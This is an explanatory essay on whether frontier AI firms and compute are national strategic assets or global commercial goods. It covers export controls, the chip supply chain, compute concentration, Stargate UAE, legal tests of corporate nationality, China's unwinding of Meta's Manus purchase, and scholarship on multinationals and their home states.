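# Frontier AI Firms and Compute: National Strategic Assets or Global Commercial Goods?

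## What is being disputed?

Frontier AI firms are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, or that supply the leading chips those models need. Most are American or Chinese, but they raise money and find customers around the world. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has around one billion users worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its backers include MGX, an investment company with Abu Dhabi funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins Silver Lake in Deal for Intel’s Altera* (2025). A government can still halt such business. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the US Commerce Department told OpenAI's rival Anthropic to obtain licenses before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not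 quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Some people see frontier AI firms and the compute they rely on as strategic assets, which a state treats as part of its power and may therefore restrict, command or own. Compute means the chips, and the data centers that house them, that developers use to train and run AI models. Others see the firms and their compute as global commercial goods, which a company sells to any customer who can pay, in any country, with profits going to shareholders of any nationality.

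The disagreement is sharper for AI than for some earlier technologies because private money came first, leaving the US government with a large stake in a technology it mostly did not pay for. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, contrast AI with nuclear energy. The US government built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way for private power plants only about a decade later. Companies, by contrast, have led AI development while people are still discovering its capabilities and dangers. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private US investment in AI in 2024. The years differ and the first figure excludes military spending, but neither difference is large enough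 to explain the gap.

### What an export license is

Much of the state's control over these firms comes from export licenses, which are government permissions to send a particular item to a particular foreign buyer. The government lists the goods and technology it wants to control, and a company that ships a listed item to a restricted destination without a license breaks the law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for commercial technology with military uses. Its officials can approve a sale, refuse it or attach conditions. In November 2025, for example, the department let two Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain of Saudi Arabia, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's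 *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Officials can also loosen or tighten their review of applications. As IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains, a BIS rule of January 2026 allowed case-by-case review of sales to China for chips up to the performance of Nvidia's older H200. A license requirement is therefore weaker than a ban, and it gives the state a say over the sale but no shares in the seller or part of the profit.

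### From chip to customer

A frontier model depends on a chain of companies in several countries, beginning with chip designers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon, also American, supply much of the rest. Huawei is the main Chinese designer, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 output of AI compute at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

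Chip manufacturers use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, a step called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* reports total net sales of €32.7 billion. According to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog-fueled surge* (2026), China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, partly because of US export restrictions.

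Taiwan dominates the next step, fabrication. Nvidia owns no leading-edge factories and sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These percentages measure sales of all contract-made chips, including those in phones, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips. Stanford HAI says that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centers.

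The processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside it in the same package and feed it data, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the market for this memory, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

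Finished chips go into data centers, which brings the supply chain back to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American data center operators, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta train frontier models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of compute, but they own very little hardware and rent what they need.

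The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. They mostly keep their best models on their own or rented servers and sell access. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba have led in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. Developers have less control over open-weight models, because they can cut off a customer who reaches a model over the internet but cannot take back a downloaded file. The customers at the end of the chain are consumers, businesses and governments, and American firms earn far more from them than Chinese firms do. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together take in about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

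No country controls every step of the chip supply chain. American designers and cloud companies need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, and each of these is a potential chokepoint where a state can cut others off. But Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, after modeling a shock to Taiwan's output and a decoupling of the American and Chinese economies.

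### How concentrated compute is

People in this debate often cite shares of "global compute", usually without saying what is being counted. The common unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that researchers calculate it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

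Researchers can then break down the totals by where the chips are or who owns them. Epoch AI's chip imports database uses customs records to trace where chips went. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to companies using sales figures, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. An older dataset, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), lists large individual installations by country.

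| Source | What it counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Where AI chips ended up | Since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | About 10%, including chips China makes itself |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Which companies own the leading AI chips | End of 2025 | Over 70% for the five hyperscalers alone | Just over 5% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Where large AI supercomputers stand | March 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

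The American figures agree closely, partly by luck, because a hyperscaler's chips may be in Ireland or Malaysia and still count as American by ownership. The Chinese figures differ by a factor of three, and the 15% is now the least reliable of them. It comes from a dataset that covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has since been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The figure is still widely used. Both Segal and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) use the 75–15 split.

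The 5%, on the other hand, understates what Chinese companies can use because it excludes chips smuggled into China despite US controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google held roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, so the total was near 20 million and Chinese companies' recorded holdings were a little over 1 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises their share to between 8% and 9%, and adding the top of the range raises it to about 13%.

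Even that leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centers abroad, which US rules generally permit, as Epoch AI points out. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using data on verified systems, also treat their Chinese numbers as a lower bound because so little is public. A fair reading is that the American lead is very large on every count, and that nobody outside China can give the Chinese share to within a few percentage points. In the ownership count, "Chinese" refers to companies based in China and does not imply that the Chinese state owns the chips.

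### Four questions in one

Whether all this belongs to a nation or to the world market is really four questions, and the answers need not match.

- **Who owns it?** Ownership covers shares in the firms and title to the chips and buildings. It can be hard to trace, since outside investors may hold part of a data center that carries a technology company's name.
- **Who gains from it?** Profits go to shareholders. Customers, suppliers, workers and tax authorities gain as well, and most of them own nothing.
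- **Who can command or deny it?** A state can make a firm serve it, or make the firm stop serving someone else, without holding a single share. Firms have some of this power themselves. Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.
- **Whose security depends on it?** A country can come to need a system that it neither owns nor controls. Abecassis and colleagues argue that states without frontier AI must choose between dependency, if they adopt American or Chinese systems, and weakness, if they hold back.

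People in this dispute often answer one of these questions with evidence about another. The presence of foreign shareholders shows that some of the profit leaves the country, but not that Washington would hesitate to block a sale. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is strong evidence about who can deny access. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from it that access to frontier models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. But the order is not evidence about who collects the revenue when the models are available.

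Global sales can also make AI firms and compute more valuable as strategic assets. Gertz and Kilcrease want the United States to limit China's access to advanced chips while encouraging other countries to build on American infrastructure, so that access can depend on alignment with US security interests. Worldwide sales are the source of strategic power in this plan, because a customer who never bought American technology has no access to lose. But each use of that power gives customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Segal similarly warns that if Washington oversteps or politicizes its relationship with American companies, foreign partners may come to distrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. How many customers would leave is an empirical question, and it depends on what else they could buy.

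### One data center, several answers

Stargate UAE, a computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, shows how widely the answers can differ. It is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The cluster is to cost $30 billion and reach 1 gigawatt, more than half the power capacity of OpenAI's entire computing fleet at the end of 2025. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. G42 is building the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia is to supply its GB300 systems, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. Another American company, Cisco, and Japan's SoftBank are also partners.

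Ownership ties the project mainly to the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls the builder, G42, as The Straits Times reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But the American investment firm Silver Lake has a minority stake in G42, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, the American operator.

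Stargate UAE benefits several parties. Nvidia sells the chips, and OpenAI and Oracle get capacity close to new customers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the UAE gets computing power and nationwide access to ChatGPT, and in return it is to invest in OpenAI's American data centers. OpenAI also says the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half of the world's population, but that figure counts everyone in range, and actual customers may be far fewer.

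The United States has more power than the UAE over command and denial. The chips cannot be exported without its permission, and the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China to get them. The two governments also committed to check who uses the campus and to reserve its compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE also has leverage because the campus is on its territory. Iran has shown that a third state can deny computing power without any legal claim to it. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, it damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target.

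The site looks least like an ordinary commercial property when it comes to security. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, so an outage could disrupt much of the government. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Customers in other countries would also depend on it, with no say over American licenses or Emirati air defenses. By September 2026, Emirati officials were planning to spread the later phases across the country and considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains, according to Reuters sources cited in The Straits Times. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

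## What makes a company American or Chinese?

People who discuss Stargate UAE call G42 Emirati and OpenAI American, which assumes some way of assigning companies to countries. This is often easy. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. It is harder when founders register a company in one country, run it from a second and hire their engineers in a third. A company's corporate nationality is the state it legally belongs to. Lawyers have developed several tests for it, for different purposes.

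### Place of incorporation

Under the traditional test, a company belongs to the state where it is registered. The International Court of Justice (1970), the main court of the United Nations, relied on this test in a dispute over the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company. The company had its registered office in Toronto, and its subsidiaries produced and distributed electricity in Spain. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948. Belgium later sued Spain, arguing that the Spanish authorities had wiped out the investment of Belgians who held 88% of the shares.

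Belgium was claiming a right of diplomatic protection, which lets a state seek redress from another state for harm to its own nationals. The judges rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. They reasoned that any wrong had infringed the company's rights, not its shareholders', and that only Canada could bring a claim for the company. They also worried that letting every shareholder's government sue would produce competing claims, because shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands. A government whose citizens held 1% of the shares would have as good a case as one whose citizens held 90%. Canada had taken up the company's cause for some years and then dropped it, but the judges held that a state can stop protecting a company without the right passing to anyone else.

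The test gives a single answer that anyone can check in a register, but it is also the easiest to evade, because founders choose where to register. The judges observed that founders often pick a country for tax or other advantages, and they saw nothing unfair in founders accepting the risk of weak protection in return. That reasoning works when nationality is a benefit that founders may choose to risk, but it works badly when nationality brings restrictions, because a company can escape them by registering elsewhere.

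The judgment also gives less support than the basic rule suggests to companies that have only a registered address in their chosen country. The judges stressed that Barcelona Traction had been under Canadian law for more than 50 years, had kept its accounts and share registers in Canada, and had held board meetings there for many years.

### Real seat

Some states require more than registration. Under the real seat test, a company belongs to the country where its managers actually run it. The International Court of Justice noted that some governments had protected a company registered under their law only if its seat, management or center of control was also in their territory. The aim is to tie a company to a country where its business has a real connection. English judges applied a similar idea in tax cases, treating a company as resident wherever its central control and management were.

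To evade this test, a company has to move its executives, or at least its board meetings. That is harder than filing papers in another country, but not very hard for a software company, which has no factories or mines to leave behind. The test can also be inconclusive, because a group with senior managers on three continents may have no single seat.

### Control by owners or managers

Under the third test, a company's nationality depends on who controls it. The classic statement of this test comes from the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916). Continental Tyre was an English company, with its registered office in London, that sold tires made in Germany by its German parent. The parent held 23,398 of its 25,000 shares, and Germans held all the others except one. That share belonged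 to the company secretary, who was born in Germany and had become a British subject in 1910. All the directors were German. In October 1914, weeks after the First World War began, Continental Tyre sued the carmaker Daimler for about £5,600 owed for goods delivered before the war. Daimler objected that paying would be trading with the enemy.

The lower courts found for Continental Tyre because it was a separate English legal person, but the House of Lords reversed them. Lord Parker, joined by three other judges, wrote that a company registered in Britain is presumably a friend, but takes on an enemy character if the people who in fact control it live in an enemy country or take instructions from the enemy, wherever they live. The nationality of shareholders could not settle the matter alone, though it could be evidence of who was in control. According to the case summary *Daimler Co Ltd v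 Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain) Limited*, Lord Parker thought it relevant who could "make and unmake" the company's officers. Lord Halsbury went further and called the company a hostile partnership in substance, comparing its English registration to an English-made bag containing gold for the enemy.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The judges threw out the lawsuit because the secretary had no authority to start it, so they did not need a theory of corporate nationality. Two of the eight, Lord Shaw and Lord Parmoor, thought that the company was not an enemy at all. Politicians still adopted the broad reading. Within a week of the ruling, a member of Parliament asked for a list of firms under enemy control, on the grounds that registration does not make a German-controlled company British (Hansard, 1916). The minister replied that the ruling did not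 necessarily affect every firm then under supervision. In 1970, the International Court of Justice treated such wartime measures as economic warfare justified by necessity and did not extend them to peacetime claims.

Owners can evade a control test by holding shares through nominees, staying just under the threshold, or separating voting rights from rights to profits. Anthropic's structure, which it adopted for other reasons, shows how far that separation can go. Its founders' company gets a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits, while other shareholders own nearly all the economic value. An independent trust chooses a majority of the board. Anyone testing who controls Anthropic must first decide which of these powers counts as control.

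Chinese regulators avoid this problem by defining control very broadly. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou 2026) explains that, under China's rules on foreign investment, an investor has control if it holds more than 50% of the shares, has enough votes to materially influence shareholder or board decisions, or can otherwise materially influence the company's business decisions, personnel, finances or technology. Few arrangements fall outside this definition, but a company cannot easily tell in advance whether it applies.

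### Further tests in US export law

Export-control officials want to know where a chip or a design will end up, so they have added their own tests of a company's nationality. One is the location of the company's headquarters or of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. Since November 2026, exporters have needed licenses to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that sell significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese group cannot escape this test by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, but it might by moving its top company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore also requires exporters and data centers to check for Chinese ownership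 or control.

Another test is ownership. The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it restricts on security or foreign policy grounds. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the affiliates rule, which extended those restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. Officials modeled it on the Treasury Department's similar rule for financial sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

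The rule added stakes together, so it covered a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. Restrictions also passed down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of firm B, and firm B owned half of firm C, then C was restricted too, although the listed company's indirect share of C was only a quarter. But a firm in which listed companies owned 49% was not covered, which gave owners an incentive to keep their combined stake just below half. The rule also did not apply to companies simply because they were Chinese, so a Beijing start-up with no listed owners was no more restricted by it than one in Paris.

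The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. After talks between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in South Korea, the United States suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and China suspended new export restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The suspension covers owners from every country. It now runs through January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, a company does not face Entity List restrictions merely because a listed company owns it.

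Export officials also look at the nationality of individual employees. US regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Even a company that officials treat as American may therefore need a license to show certain chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its own California office, because doing so counts as an export to China. The rule is meant to control knowledge that people can take home with them. It stops applying to an engineer who becomes a US permanent resident, and it treats one who has since become a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

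### Anthropic's rule for its customers

Companies apply nationality tests as well. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in unsupported regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

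Anthropic's main reason for the ban was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their employees prefer. Such companies could use Anthropic's models to build tools for hostile militaries or for distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Affected customers could include ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

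Anthropic's rule is broader than the government's affiliates rule, which came out a few weeks later, because it covers owners headquartered in China whether or not Washington has put them on a list. On percentage alone, it is slightly narrower. A joint venture with exactly 50% Chinese ownership meets the affiliates rule's threshold but not Anthropic's "more than 50%", though Anthropic could still exclude it on the ground of control.

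The rule cost Anthropic money, but the exact amount is unclear. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) quotes an executive who put the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". The company's chief executive later wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it had forgone "several hundred million dollars". Neither source gives a time period. Amodei was also describing firms "linked to the Chinese Communist Party", which may not be the same customers, and he was writing during a dispute with the Pentagon, when he had reason to stress the company's sacrifices for national security. Still, both figures are large enough to show that the rule was more than symbolic.

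### Manus, from Wuhan to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that when Manus launched in March 2025, Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models had drawn worldwide attention.

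That summer, the company moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Chinese technology companies often set up offshore structures to access foreign capital, as Zhou notes, but Manus also shut down its operations in China. In December 2025, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. O'Melveny says the deal closed that month, and Manus has since treated December 29 as the date Meta took over, though some later reports call the deal "proposed".

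The table applies each test to Manus before and after the sale.

| Test | After the move to Singapore | After the sale to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Singapore | Singapore |
| Real seat | Singapore | Singapore, or the United States if Meta's executives ran it |
| Control, as in the Daimler case | Singapore, if the people in charge lived there and took no instructions from China | United States |
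| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Singapore | United States |
| Affiliates rule (suspended since November 2025) | Restricted only if listed entities owned at least half | Not restricted, because Meta is not a listed entity |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Barred only if companies based in China owned more than half, or if control otherwise came from China | Not barred |
| Nationality of employees | China, for each employee whose latest citizenship was Chinese | The same |

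A list of shareholders would be enough to fill in the two ownership rows for the period before the sale. After the sale, the company was Singaporean or American by every test that classifies it as a whole. The only test result still pointing to China was the citizenship of some of its people.

Chinese authorities still treated Manus as Chinese. In January 2026, the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, foreign investment and national security, according to Business Today's *China blocks Meta-Manus deal amid rising scrutiny over AI tech transfers* (2026). Manus executives reportedly faced restrictions on leaving China during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's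 top economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. O'Melveny calls it the first completed deal that China has ordered companies to unwind under the security review system for foreign investment it has had since 2021.

The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Its legal basis was the foreign investment review, which covers direct and indirect foreign investment in China. An American company's purchase of a Singapore company could fall under that review only if something about Manus counted as being in China. The NDRC treated the deal as a foreign investment in the Manus "project", the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. O'Melveny takes the use of "project" instead of a legal entity's name as a sign that officials were looking beyond Manus's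 corporate form to the Chinese business behind it.

Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, calls the principle "substance over form". Under this principle, Manus remained Chinese because its founders were Chinese, its engineers had largely developed the technology in China, and much of its data had links to China. Zhou thinks that officials also saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade regulation, and did not want a leading American company to gain a technology they considered strategic. These are Zhou's inferences, since the NDRC did not give its reasons. Officials may have had a narrower basis, such as a remaining subsidiary or assets in China. But the word "project" and the commission's decision to undo the whole purchase fit Zhou's account better.

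O'Melveny offers a more practical reason why Chinese officials chose the security review. It let them reverse a change of ownership quickly and with almost no explanation. Controls on technology exports or data transfers would not have let them reverse it, and merger law would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision.

Beijing's order ended Meta's ownership of Manus even though both companies had their headquarters outside China, and Beijing did not require Manus to move back. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the acquisition. By September, it was independent again under its original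 founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

### When the tests disagree

Governments tend to choose the test that suits the power they want to use. When a state protects a company abroad, it usually goes by where the company is incorporated, because other states need to know which government they are dealing with. When a state wants to restrict a company for security reasons, registration counts for much less, because security officials worry more about missing a company they should restrict than about restricting one by mistake. British judges relied on a company's German managers instead of its registration in 1916, and American officials have relied on parent companies and majority owners. Chinese officials set aside registration, headquarters and ownership, and relied on where Manus had first developed.

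American and Chinese officials determine a company's nationality differently. A company can check whether it meets an American test such as the 50% line, and can therefore plan around it. The Chinese approach in the Manus case is harder to plan around, because a company cannot change where its engineers first wrote its software. This creates uncertainty for every founder who leaves China and every foreign buyer who might want the company. American tests are also uncertain, because a government keeps a test only as long as it finds it useful, and Washington set aside the affiliates rule as part of a trade bargain.

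No court settles disputes between governments that use different tests to claim the same company. Barcelona Traction settled who may bring a diplomatic claim, but it gives Singapore or Meta no legal basis for refusing an order from Beijing. In practice, the strength of a government's claim depends on its ability to penalize the people and businesses involved. This conflict is mostly hypothetical for leading American developers such as Anthropic, because their registration, headquarters and management are all American. Their foreign shareholders do little to change that. The International Court of Justice would not let a Belgian stake of 88% outweigh a Canadian registration, and even in wartime Lord Parker did not think that shareholders' nationality was enough.

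## Do multinational firms serve their home states?

A company such as Anthropic can be legally American without making the United States stronger or doing what Washington wants. Since the 1960s, when American manufacturers were opening factories around the world, scholars have debated whether firms in other industries serve their home states. They have given four main answers: firms outgrow states; firms stay rooted in their home country and depend on its power; states can use whichever firms sit at the hubs of global networks; and the largest technology firms are powers in their own right. Most of these scholars had carmakers, banks or social networks in mind, so some of their evidence applies to AI better than the rest.

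### Firms that outgrow states

Raymond Vernon published the main results of his Harvard project on American multinationals as *Sovereignty at Bay* in 1971. The book begins, "Suddenly, it seems, the sovereign states are feeling naked" (quoted in Kobrin 2009, *Sovereignty@Bay*). *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000) explains that Vernon started from a mismatch between states, which govern one territory and answer to their citizens, and multinationals, which work in many territories and answer to their shareholders. Each government can regulate only the part of the company inside its borders, and none has enough information to understand the whole.

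Many readers concluded that Vernon thought the nation-state was finished. Ten years later, he protested that people remembered the book's title and forgot its message. According to Kobrin, the title rested on three more modest propositions: most governments would be reluctant to give up the advantages that multinationals bring, a subsidiary with a global parent could never serve one government single-mindedly, and multinationals could not avoid being used by one state to influence another. If the last proposition is right, a government may lose some control over a company's factories and profits and still use the company to influence other countries.

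By the 1990s, Vernon had moved closer to the view that readers had taken from the title. He argued in *Where Are the Multinationals Headed?* (1993) that a company's national origin was rapidly becoming less useful for explaining its behavior, and that the market for its products explained more. American managers increasingly judged sites around the world on their merits, except where governments forced them to treat home and foreign sites differently. Export controls impose such a distinction, so the trend Vernon described may not hold for the companies they cover.

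Kobrin also argues that research in industries such as semiconductors has become so expensive that sales in even the largest national market cannot pay for it. A state that wants leading technology must therefore let its companies sell abroad, and it may lose the technology if it controls them too tightly. Companies also work through alliances, whose home government can be unclear. Stargate UAE, for example, has American, Emirati and Japanese partners.

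### Reich and Tyson on who "us" is

Robert Reich, who later became President Clinton's labor secretary, compared two imaginary companies in "Who Is Us?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1990). Corporation A has American headquarters and American owners, but most of its employees are foreign, and it does much of its research and most of its complex manufacturing abroad. Corporation B has foreign headquarters and mostly foreign owners, but it does much of its research and most of its manufacturing in the United States. Reich thought Corporation B mattered more to America's economic future, because living standards depend on the skills and productivity of the people who work in the country. He concluded that the government should invest in American workers and treat all global companies alike.

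The economist Laura Tyson, who later chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, accepted that the interests of companies and countries can differ, but argued in *They Are Not Us* (1991) that very few companies looked like Corporation A. In 1988, American multinationals had 78% of their assets, 70% of their sales and 74% of their employees at home. They also kept their better jobs there. In manufacturing, pay per employee was about 17% higher in the parent companies than in their affiliates in other developed countries. Research had moved least, with only 8.6% done abroad in 1988, down from 9.4% in 1980.

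Reich (1991), in *Who Do We Think They Are?*, called these figures tautological, arguing that a company counts as an American multinational only if most of its business is in the United States. That objection fails on Reich's own terms, since Corporation A is an American company with most of its employees abroad. Reich answered Tyson's claim that the home shares had risen since 1977 more convincingly. Many domestic companies had first invested abroad in those years, so they entered the statistics with nearly all their business still at home. Adding them could raise the average home share even if every older multinational was shifting business abroad.

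Reich preferred to look at profits and new investment. In the first half of 1990, foreign affiliates earned a record 43% of their American parents' profits. American companies increased their capital spending abroad by 17% that year, compared with less than 7% at home. Reich wrote that money is "unpatriotic," whereas people mostly stay where they are. He also complained that US trade officials were pressing Japan to accept Motorola's phones and pagers, which the company made mostly in Kuala Lumpur. Success would help Motorola's shareholders but do little for American workers.

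Neither Tyson nor Reich had changed position by 2005, when *The American Prospect*, which had published their exchange, asked who had been right. Tyson (2005) reported that American multinationals still had 77% of their production and 74% of their employees at home in 2001. Tyson now put the 1977 employment share at nearly 78%, which seems inconsistent with the earlier claim that 74% in 1988 was a rise, so the two articles probably used different versions of the statistics. Reich (2005) replied that 48% of US imports came from American companies' operations abroad. Both could be right, because a company can keep three-quarters of its employees at home and still import a great deal from its foreign factories.

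Reich did admit one mistake. Companies that had become more global and depended less on American workers had still used their political influence in Washington to reduce taxes, which prevented the public investment he had counted on.

Reich and Tyson were closer on defense. Tyson thought foreign companies could never fully substitute for American ones in national security, and worried about relying on a few foreign suppliers for any essential product. Six Japanese companies dominated the world supply of DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, and Tyson saw compelling evidence that they had controlled its supply to foreign computer makers during a shortage in 1987 and 1988. Reich agreed that the government should buy critical technologies from several suppliers and require companies to keep some research in the United States, with American staff, but wanted the same rules for American companies.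 Under Reich's approach, a government would consider where an AI data center is and who works there before considering who owns it.

### Firms rooted in their home country

The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued in *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975) that multinationals could operate so freely because of American power. After 1945, the United States protected Western Europe and Japan, supplied the main international currency and pressed for open markets. American companies expanded within that order, much as British investors had relied on British power in the nineteenth century. On this view, the companies would lose some of their freedom if American power declined. But Gilpin did not think they necessarily strengthened the United States in return, because their investments abroad also took capital and technology to its competitors.

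In *The Myth of the Global Corporation* (1998), Paul Doremus, William Keller, Louis Pauly and Simon Reich compared large American, German and Japanese multinationals. They found that the companies still differed by home country in how they raised money, who supervised their managers, where they did research and how they invested abroad. American managers were accountable mainly to stock market investors, while many German and Japanese managers had long-standing ties to banks or allied companies. The book traces these differences to institutions in each home country, and their persistence suggests that globalization was not erasing the companies' nationality.

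In *American Economic Power Hasn't Declined—It Globalized!* (2013), Sean Starrs argued that national output had become a poor measure of economic power. A phone assembled in China counts toward Chinese exports, even if an American company takes most of the profit. Starrs therefore sorted the world's 2,000 largest listed companies by home country and found that American companies earned the largest share of profits in most sectors. Americans also owned most of the stock in the leading American companies.

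None of this shows that a company will obey its home government. Kobrin describes Cold War trade disputes that provide better evidence. In 1964, the US Treasury learned that the French subsidiary of Fruehauf, an American company, had agreed to supply trailers that would eventually go to China. American law prohibited such trade, but French law allowed it, and France regarded the subsidiary as a French company. The Treasury went to Fruehauf's American headquarters rather than the subsidiary, and told headquarters to make the subsidiary withdraw or face penalties.

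The results in the Fruehauf case were mixed, but from the 1950s to the 1970s American multinationals usually stopped their subsidiaries from trading with prohibited countries. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration tried to use American subsidiaries and technology licenses to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, but most European governments opposed the attempt, and it failed. The US government could command companies abroad through their American headquarters, but this was not enough when host governments resisted together.

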